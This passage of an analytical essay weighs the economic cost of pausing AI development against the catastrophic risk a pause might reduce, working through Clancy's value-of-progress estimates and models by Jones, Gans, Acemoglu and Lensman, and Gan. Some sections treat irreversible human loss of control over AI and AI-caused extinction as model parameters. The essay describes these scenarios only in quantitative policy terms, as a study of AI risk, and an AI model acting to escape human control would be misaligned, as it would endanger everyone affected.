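Clancy also built a more careful model, described in *What is progress worth?*, with an online calculator. The model compares two futures. In one, the government adopts a policy that speeds up progress for a year. In the other, people instead receive just enough cash every year to leave them as well off as the policy would have. The model then calculates how much a fund would need today to make all those payments if it earned a market interest rate. That sum is the most anyone should pay for the policy.

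The model uses the market rate as its discount rate by default, but users can change it. Because this rate is for money, the objection that a life in 2060 matters as much as a life today doesn't apply to it directly. The model converts each year's gain in income and health into the dollars that would make up for losing it, then discounts those dollars. Freeman and Groom recommend much the same procedure for health in British public projects.

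The calculator follows people's incomes and life expectancy for 300 years, according to Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026). Its default settings again give 1.2 trillion dollars. Coefficient Giving is the philanthropic funder where Clancy works, and his part of it pays for efforts to speed up progress.

The match is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on two differences roughly cancelling out. The rough sum covers 25 years and doesn't discount future gains, while the model covers twelve times as long and discounts them. Whether the differences cancel depends on the interest rate. The table's figures, which are not Clancy's, value only the income gain, for a constant population whose income grows by 2 percent a year and stays 0.1 percent higher than it otherwise would be.

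| Years counted | At 2 percent | At 3 percent | At 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.77 trillion | $0.68 trillion | $0.46 trillion |
| 300 | $9.2 trillion | $3.0 trillion | $0.65 trillion |

Discounted at 7 percent, 300 years of income gains are worth a little less than the 765 billion dollars in the rough sum. At 3 percent they are worth four times as much, and at 2 percent twelve times. A real fund would also have to earn the assumed rate for three centuries, which no investment can guarantee.

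Unlike the rough sum, the model also counts people who haven't been born yet. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2023), one of the papers behind the model, measures growth in welfare by counting how many people are alive as well as how much each consumes. On this measure, welfare has grown by more than 6 percent a year around the world since 1960, compared with 2 percent for consumption per person. The difference comes from population growth, which the paper multiplies by a factor averaging nearly 3 to reflect the value of being alive. Someone who holds a person-affecting view would reject much of that difference, because it comes from adding people rather than making anyone's life better.

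### Eighteen days, and then a year

It is hard to judge whether a trillion dollars is a lot for a whole country, so it helps to consider the 18 days of progress it represents. Clancy also uses time to measure faster science in the interview *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, where ten years of progress at a 10 percent faster rate puts the world about a year ahead.

If 18 days of American progress are worth 1.24 trillion dollars, one day is worth about 68 billion. A full year without any progress would cost about 25 trillion, twenty times the value of Clancy's small boost, with 15.3 trillion in lost income and 9.6 trillion in lost health. Clancy's inputs put American output at about 30.6 trillion dollars a year, so the loss would be roughly 80 percent of a year's output. Clancy doesn't make this calculation.

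The 25 trillion dollars is a fair estimate of the loss from a year in which nothing in the American economy or American medicine improves. Stopping one source of progress costs less, even one as broad as science. In his earlier report, Clancy expects a year without science to lower income by 0.25 percent, an eighth of the 2 percent gap that a full stop would cause. With his figure, the same calculation over 25 years gives 1.9 trillion dollars of lost income instead of 15.3 trillion.

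He gets the smaller gap by first splitting growth in half. Science and technology contribute about 1 percentage point a year, and things like rising education contribute the other point. He then assumes that the technological half would mostly continue for a while, because companies could keep turning older discoveries into products. For health, he credits science with about 56 percent of the rise in life expectancy. If that share holds in the United States, the lost health is worth 5.4 trillion dollars, and a year without science costs 7.3 trillion in total, less than a third of the cost of a year without progress.

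According to that report, there is also a long lag between a discovery and its effect on ordinary people. The sum covers only 25 years, so if the income gap opened after ten years, just 15 years of it would count, and the total would fall from 1.9 trillion to 1.1 trillion.

### Krier's use of the figure

In June 2026 Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, recommended Clancy's article and applied it to pausing AI, in a post that Marginal Revolution reproduced under the title *Séb Krier*. He wrote that talk of a pause makes him think of the value that would be lost over time, the poverty that would persist and the people who would die because medical advances came late. He allowed that a pause might be worth considering in some circumstances, but thought the "evidentiary bar" should be high.

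Krier is right that a small, brief change in growth can be worth a lot, and he doesn't claim that a pause would cost any particular sum. But he misdescribes where the trillion dollars comes from. He says the gain "recurs and compounds every year afterward", but in Clancy's rough calculation the gain is the same 90 dollars every year, and in a growing economy it stays at 0.1 percent. He also attributes the whole trillion to higher output, although nearly 40 percent of it comes from longer lives.

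Clancy's headline figure covers only Americans, so it leaves out the poverty Krier mentions and is probably too low for his purpose. If an extra dollar does twice as much good for someone with half the income, it does a hundred times as much for a person living on 900 dollars a year as for one living on 90,000. A pause that delayed cheap medical advice or better seeds in poor countries could therefore do much more harm than you would guess from its cost in dollars.

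The larger difficulty is that Clancy estimated the value of progress in general, while a pause would stop progress in AI. To apply Clancy's estimate to a pause, Krier would need to know how much of the yearly 2 percent depends on new AI models. If a twentieth of it does, halting new models for a year would lose about $1.2 trillion, the same amount that Clancy's boost would gain. If future AI would make the economy grow several times as fast, the loss would be far greater than any figure in Clancy's article.

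Clancy's earlier report contains a direct warning about the second possibility. He discounts future welfare by 2 percent a year because the world may change so much that past trends no longer predict a policy's effects. Of that 2 percent, 1.6 points are the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives, 0.3 points are for some other major economic break, and 0.08 are for extinction. In his main model, he also assumes that pausing science would not change these probabilities. A pause in AI development is meant to change them, so his method suits a pause in chemistry, for example, much better than a pause in AI.

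AI's share of growth can't be read directly from the national accounts either. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent between July and September, revised from a first estimate of 3.4 percent. Because these are annual rates for a single quarter, the revision raised estimated output by about 0.2 percent, twice the lead that Clancy values at over a trillion dollars. A change of that size could go unnoticed, so estimates of what AI adds to growth have to come from models.

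### Nadeau's objection

Nadeau objected that the gain isn't permanent. The objection draws on Ord's case of a moving end date, in which people who get 18 days ahead also reach the end 18 days early.

This objection fails against Clancy's rough calculation, which counts 25 years of extra income for people who are already alive. They receive the 90 dollars a year whether humanity ends in ten thousand years or a billion, and whether or not that date moves. A catastrophe within the 25 years would cut the income short. That risk should be estimated separately, but it doesn't make the income temporary.

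The objection is much stronger against Krier's wording, because a gain that recurs "every year afterward" never ends. Anyone who adds up benefits to all future generations has to say how the series ends. For the 300-year model, the objection's strength is somewhere in between. At a 3 percent interest rate, 77 percent of the model's income gain comes after the first 25 years, but at a 7 percent rate that share is 30 percent. An end date within the next three centuries would therefore matter much more to someone who discounts at a low rate.

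Even then, Ord's argument wouldn't show that a pause is harmless. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, he says he isn't arguing that advancing progress is bad. He also says his reasoning doesn't affect the case for progress over stasis, which is the relevant comparison if a pause might never end.

### Half a point of growth for one year

Suppose a pause in AI lowers American growth from 2 percent to 1.5 percent for one year. The half point is a plausible assumption. On Jones's main path, AI and other automation add slightly under 0.3 points a year to growth until 2040 and about 0.7 points a year in the following two decades. Those figures include gains from existing models, so half a point is on the high side for a pause in the next few years that leaves those models in use.

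Half a percent of 90,000 dollars is 450 dollars a person, or 153 billion a year for the country. The rest depends on what happens to the gap:

| What happens to the gap | Lost income |
|---|---|
| Stays the same for 25 years | $3.8 trillion |
| Closes evenly over five years | $0.4 trillion |

In the second case, the gap averages half its starting size and lasts a fifth as long, so the loss is a tenth as large. Both rows use Clancy's shortcuts and leave out discounting. Discounting would lower the first figure more than the second because more of the first loss comes late.

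Losing half a point out of two means losing a quarter of a year's progress. If medicine also fell three months behind, Clancy's method would add a loss of 0.025 years of life per person, worth 2.4 trillion dollars. Catching up later would recover less of this loss than of the lost income, because some patients would die before the better treatments came. Rapid catch-up would therefore reduce the 3.8 trillion dollar income loss much more than the 2.4 trillion dollar health loss.

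The pause in this example costs about as much as opponents of a slowdown would expect if AI changes the economy gradually. Those who expect growth of 13 percent a year by 2040 would put the gap from a year's delay at around 10 percent of income, twenty times the gap in this example. They may be right, but nearly all of their figure comes from the growth forecast, for which Clancy's article provides no support.

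### Questions to ask of any such figure

1. What is the baseline? An estimate should compare the slowed path with the path the world would otherwise have taken, and give the growth rate it assumes for each. If the unslowed path has growth of 13 percent, the case for that forecast deserves more scrutiny than the sum that follows it.
2. How much of the lost progress needs the AI that the slowdown holds back? Progress in general includes existing models, and a great deal that has nothing to do with AI.
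3. Does the world make up the lost ground, and how quickly? An author who multiplies one year's loss by 25 has assumed that it doesn't, often without saying so.
4. How many years does the estimate cover? If it covers a working life, the end of history can be left out. If it covers everyone who will ever live, it needs an end date, and a view on whether progress moves it.
5. What is the discount rate, and does it apply to money or to welfare? If the estimate includes health, it should also say whether the value of a year of life rises with income.
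6. Whose benefits does it count? Clancy's headline covers 340 million Americans, though his model can also run for the whole world. A slowdown that binds every developer affects more than eight billion people, some of whom will die before the benefits arrive.

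## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk it removes

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes AI. Suppose AI's benefits are worth 100 trillion dollars today, but launching the AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that prevents all of them. Their expected value is 90 trillion dollars. At a discount rate of 3 percent, postponing the benefits by a year reduces their value without a catastrophe from 100 trillion to about 97 trillion. To keep the expected value at 90 trillion, the risk has to fall from 10 percent to 7.3 percent during that year.

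Under other patterns, a one-year delay has to reduce the risk by a larger or smaller amount to be worthwhile. In this table, benefits grow by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent.

| Effect of a one-year delay | Share of V lost | Fall in risk needed, starting from 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| People start using AI late, but it keeps improving meanwhile | 1.0 percent | 0.9 points |
| Everything comes late, but the gap closes by 10 percent a year | 1.2 percent | 1.1 points |
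| Everything comes a year late | 3.0 percent | 2.7 points |
| Everything comes a year late and stays 1 percent lower for good | 3.9 percent | 3.7 points |
| Everything comes a year late, with a 3 percent chance that it never comes | 5.9 percent | 5.6 points |

To be worthwhile, a pause that might become permanent has to remove six times as much risk as a delay that only holds back AI's use. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works, but disagree about a pause because they differ on whether the benefits would be postponed or lost.

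### When to stop waiting

If people launch AI after t years, its expected benefits are worth e^(−rt)(1 − p)V today, where p is the risk of catastrophe at launch. Another year of waiting lowers this value by a share r, because everything comes later. It also raises the chance of success, 1 − p, by however much the risk falls. Under pure postponement, it is therefore worth waiting as long as

(yearly fall in p)/(1 − p) > r.

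V cancels out because larger benefits increase both the loss from a delay and the importance of protecting those benefits. The expectation that AI's benefits will be enormous is therefore not enough to justify launching sooner.

Take a risk of 10 percent that falls at a rate of a fifth a year, or 2 percentage points a year at first. Dividing 2 points by the 90 percent chance of success gives 2.2 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, people should launch now. At 2 percent they should wait, but not for long, because a fifth of a smaller risk is a smaller fall. The ratio drops to 2 percent once the risk reaches 9.1 percent, which takes about six months. In general, if the risk falls at a rate λ, people should launch when it reaches

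p* = r/(r + λ).

If the benefits are worth 1 trillion dollars a year, waiting those six months raises the expected value by about 23 billion dollars, on a total of 45 trillion. Launching a few months too early or too late reduces the expected value only slightly when the risk is close to p*. An error in λ reduces it much more, since a year's wait that makes AI no safer loses about 2 percent of V.

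The chance that a pause never ends adds directly to r. If a pause has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming permanent, the risk has to fall fast enough to beat 3 percent instead of 2, and the six-month wait is no longer worthwhile.

Other dangers to humanity have a similar effect, even for people who don't discount. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that something else destroys humanity, and that a successful launch would remove this danger. Replacing r with 0.1 percent gives a p* of 0.5 percent. If the risk started at 10 percent, people would wait 15 years for it to fall to that level.

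### Counting life before the launch

The rule so far gives no value to the years before the launch, but people already have lives worth living. A delay postpones only what AI would add, whereas a catastrophe would destroy both that and the lives people already have.

Let a year of life be worth 1 now and q after a successful launch. During an extra year of waiting, people have 1 instead of an expected (1 − p)q. In return, the risk falls by λp, which protects a future worth q/r. It is worth waiting as long as

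λpq/r > (1 − p)q − 1,

so people should launch when the risk reaches

p* = (1 − 1/q) × r/(r + λ).

This is the earlier threshold multiplied by the share of later welfare that comes from AI. If AI makes life twice as good, that share is a half, so people should wait until the risk is half as large. Bostrom's rule for people alive today has the same form, with deaths during the wait added to the cost. For a 10 percent risk that falls at a rate of a fifth a year, the best waits are:

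| Life after a successful launch | r = 0.5 percent | r = 2 percent | r = 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI's benefits count | 7.1 years | 6 months | Launch now |
| Ten times as good as now | 7.6 years | 1 year | Launch now |
| Twice as good as now | 10.5 years | 3.9 years | 2.1 years |

The size of the benefits now matters again. People who expect AI to make life ten times as good should wait less than people who expect it to make life twice as good, because they lose more with each year of delay. These figures measure welfare directly, so the 0.5 percent column, which uses the British Treasury's rate of pure time preference, fits them better than the 3 percent column.

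### Why faster progress can mean slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that may prove harmful. If a disaster reveals the harm, some industries won't be able to go back to the old technology. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely, so industries should adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

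In one numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the technology can't give it up when it does. The discount rate is 4 percent. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, but almost 60 years if it improves faster, by 3.8 percent a year.

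This happens because faster growth, while making a technology worth more, also makes it far worse to be stuck with a harmful one. In an industry where a disaster causes yearly damage equal to twice what the technology produces, the net loss each year equals the technology's whole output, and it grows as the technology improves. The present value of that loss is about 71 times current yearly output if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it improves by 3.8 percent. In either case, waiting another year forgoes only that year's extra output. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, adoption nearly stops.

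The result depends on damage growing with the technology's abilities. It also depends on the technology improving while people wait, so that each year of delay loses r − g of V instead of r. With a 4 percent discount rate, raising growth from 2.6 to 3.8 percent lowers the hurdle in the waiting rule from 1.4 to 0.2 percent, so a much smaller gain in safety justifies waiting. If the delay stops the technology from improving, the hurdle is 4 percent at either growth rate.

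The earlier example, with a 10 percent risk that falls at a rate of a fifth a year and a discount rate of 3 percent, changes in the same way. People should launch now if waiting postpones everything, but hold the technology back for 3.7 years if it improves by 2 percent a year while they wait. A rule that delays the release of finished models may therefore be worthwhile even when an equally long pause in training isn't.

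In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) disputes the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that people learn whether the technology is harmful simply by letting time pass. He assumes instead that they learn only by using it, so they learn nothing from a delay.

Suppose the technology brings benefits worth 1 a year but has a 40 percent chance of doing damage worth 3 a year. Using it for one year loses 0.2 on average. But that year reveals whether it is harmful, and if it isn't, people can go on using it. The 60 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second year is worth 0.58 at a 3 percent discount rate, so adopting the technology comes out 0.38 ahead. By this reasoning, it is worth adopting as long as the chance of harm is below about 50 percent. (A sign error in the formula in Gans's manuscript would put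 the limit at 97 percent.)

Gans's argument is strongest for harms that people can notice and reverse, such as misinformation or lost jobs. If people can't give the technology up, learning that it is harmful helps them less, and in Gans's own model a cautious start is then often better. The model gives no reason to learn about extinction by trial. People could also keep learning about the harms of existing models during a pause in frontier development.

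### A planner who can switch AI off

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long to run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Once people switch it off, their consumption stays forever at the level it has reached. Each extra year of use therefore permanently raises consumption by 10 percent, but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.

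To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Americans each consume about 40,000 dollars a year and value a year of life at about 250,000 dollars, roughly six times as much. The AI is worth running as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in the example. The ratio rises as people get richer, and they should switch the AI off when the ratio reaches 10.

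How long that takes depends on η, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer:

| η | Yearly risk | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | 40 | 55-fold | 33 percent |
| 2 | 1 percent | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4 percent |
| 3 | 1 percent | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2 percent |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2 percent | 0 | None | None |

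If η is 2 or more, there is a limit to how much good consumption can do, so even infinite consumption wouldn't justify a large risk of death. If η is 1, there is no limit, and Jones's planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. But at a yearly risk of 2 percent, growth divided by risk is 5, which is below today's ratio of six, so the planner never turns the AI on.

Jones finds one exception, which is when AI also helps people live longer. Even someone with a high η may then accept a large risk, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra dollars do. He also notes that poor people have more reason to take the risk than rich people, since they gain more from each dollar.

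A later extension of Jones's model lets the planner pause for six months before turning the AI on. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, and the AI then makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year. Depending on the assumptions, the pause lowers the value of the future by up to about 0.4 percent or raises it by up to about 3.3 percent. It helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by the larger amount.

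A pause helps such people because they then run the AI for longer. On Jones's original figures, cutting the yearly risk by a tenth lowers the total risk by 2.7 percentage points over 40 years of use, but by only 0.4 points over 4.5 years. The extension also calculates the best length of pause, but its author later found an error in that calculation. After the correction, pausing is the best choice in some cases where the uncorrected result was not to pause.

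### A month of safety research

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan estimates the value of a month's pause at different stages of development. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, it takes another 18 months to build AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI along the way.

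Gan adds up the danger over time as *cumulative hazard*, H. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−H), so a 75 percent risk corresponds to a hazard of 1.386. A one-month pause for safety research removes about 8 percent of all later hazard, or 0.119 at the start. Existing AI adds 0.002 during that month, so the net reduction is 0.117. This lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points.

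Later months are worth less, and from about month 16 a pause increases the risk, because the existing AI is by then so dangerous that using it for another month adds more risk than a month of research removes. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so people who wait until AI is obviously dangerous may wait too long.

Gan reports lost services separately and never weighs them against the risk. The waiting rule can weigh them, because a fall in cumulative hazard equals the fall in risk divided by the chance of success. The first month saves 0.117, while postponing AI's benefits for a month loses 0.0025 of V at a discount rate of 3 percent a year. The pause saves about 47 times as much as it loses. At 7 percent it still saves 20 times as much, so the choice among the usual discount rates hardly matters in this scenario.

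It matters far more whether safety research works as well as Gan assumes. Gan sets the productivity of this research so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. That estimate is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. At a 3 percent discount rate, the first month of a pause would still be justified if research were about 4 percent as productive as Gan assumes. If research achieved nothing, a pause followed by the same path of development would only add risk.

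The best time to pause is also uncertain. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause works best if it begins at the start. If stronger AI makes safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful, the best time to begin is month 9. Bostrom favors a late pause because stronger AI would make safety research more productive.

If computing power keeps growing during a 12-month pause at the start, developers later catch up and spend less time in each dangerous stage. This lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if they learn nothing from safety research. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8, and the benefit of an early pause could disappear if very fast progress is dangerous in itself.

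*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a similar model to study slower research instead of a full stop. Cutting the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50 to 25 percent delays the finish only from month 18 to month 22.1. The paper also finds that the value of extra time first rises and then falls as safety research becomes more productive. It falls because very productive research would remove most of the danger without a delay.

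### A separate charge for delay

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* examines whether a developer should publish an AI model at once or first give it to selected defenders, who can use it to protect computer systems before attackers get something similar. In its main example, the best choice is to publish after 1.72 years. This policy scores −1.067, in arbitrary units of welfare, compared with −1.112 for publishing at once with safeguards.

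The paper discounts benefits at 35 percent a year, so a benefit one year away keeps only 70 percent of its value. It then subtracts another 0.10 for each year of delay without explaining what this deduction covers. The model brings benefits of 0.17 a year before publication and 0.34 a year afterwards, so delaying publication by 1.72 years already loses 0.22 in discounted benefits. The separate deduction adds 0.17, which increases the apparent loss by nearly 80 percent.

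The charge counts a loss twice unless it covers something other than the benefits users miss, such as the work of supervising the defenders. Either way, it doesn't produce the paper's conclusion, because waiting comes out ahead of immediate publication even with the charge counted against it. Without the charge, the lead would grow from 0.045 to about 0.22, and the best delay would be longer.

| Model | Question | What a delay does to the benefits | Discount rate | Main result |
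|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | How fast should industries adopt a technology that may be harmful? | Users miss them while they wait, but the technology keeps improving | 4 percent | Full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster |
| Gans | What if people learn about harm only through use? | Users miss them and learn nothing | No particular rate | Faster adoption is generally better if people can reverse it |
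| Jones | How long should people run a risky AI? | Switching it off ends all further growth | Makes no difference | Between 0 and 40 years, depending on the risk and η |
| Extension of Jones's model | Should they pause for six months first? | AI's growth comes later, and ordinary growth continues | Several | Anything from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of about 3.3 percent |
| Gan | When is a pause worth most? | Improvements come later, with catch-up in some versions | 3 percent, for services only | The first month saves 0.117 of hazard, and pauses after about month 16 add risk |
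| *Who Does Withholding Delay?* | When should a developer publish a model? | They stay lower until publication | 35 percent, plus 0.10 a year | Publish after 1.72 years |

### If growth continues after the AI stops

The discount rate makes no difference in Jones's model because switching the AI off freezes consumption. The gain from another year of use and the possible loss of all future life are then constant streams that last forever, so discounting shrinks both by the same proportion.

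If the economy instead keeps growing by 2 percent a year after people switch the AI off, as it did before AI, they have a better future to lose, and each extra year of AI puts that future at risk. The calculations that follow are not Jones's. With η at 1, the continuing growth adds 0.02/ρ to the value of a year of life, where ρ is pure time preference. At a ρ of 2 percent it adds 1, so people should switch the AI off when Jones's ratio reaches 9 instead of 10. Ten years of AI growth raise the ratio by 1, so they should switch it off ten years earlier.

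| After the AI stops | Pure time preference | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | Any rate | 40 | 33 percent |
| Growth of 2 percent | 3 percent | 33 | 28 percent |
| Growth of 2 percent | 2 percent | 30 | 26 percent |
| Growth of 2 percent | 1 percent | 20 | 18 percent |
| Growth of 2 percent | 0.5 percent | 0 | None |

Someone with a ρ of 0.5 percent would now never turn the AI on, but would run it for 40 years in Jones's version. In the extension of his model that spreads growth and risk over time, ordinary growth also shortens the best period of use, in one case from 37 years to 15. Some growth would probably continue during a frontier pause, so Jones's 40 years is too long even for a planner with an η of 1 who faces a yearly risk of 1 percent.
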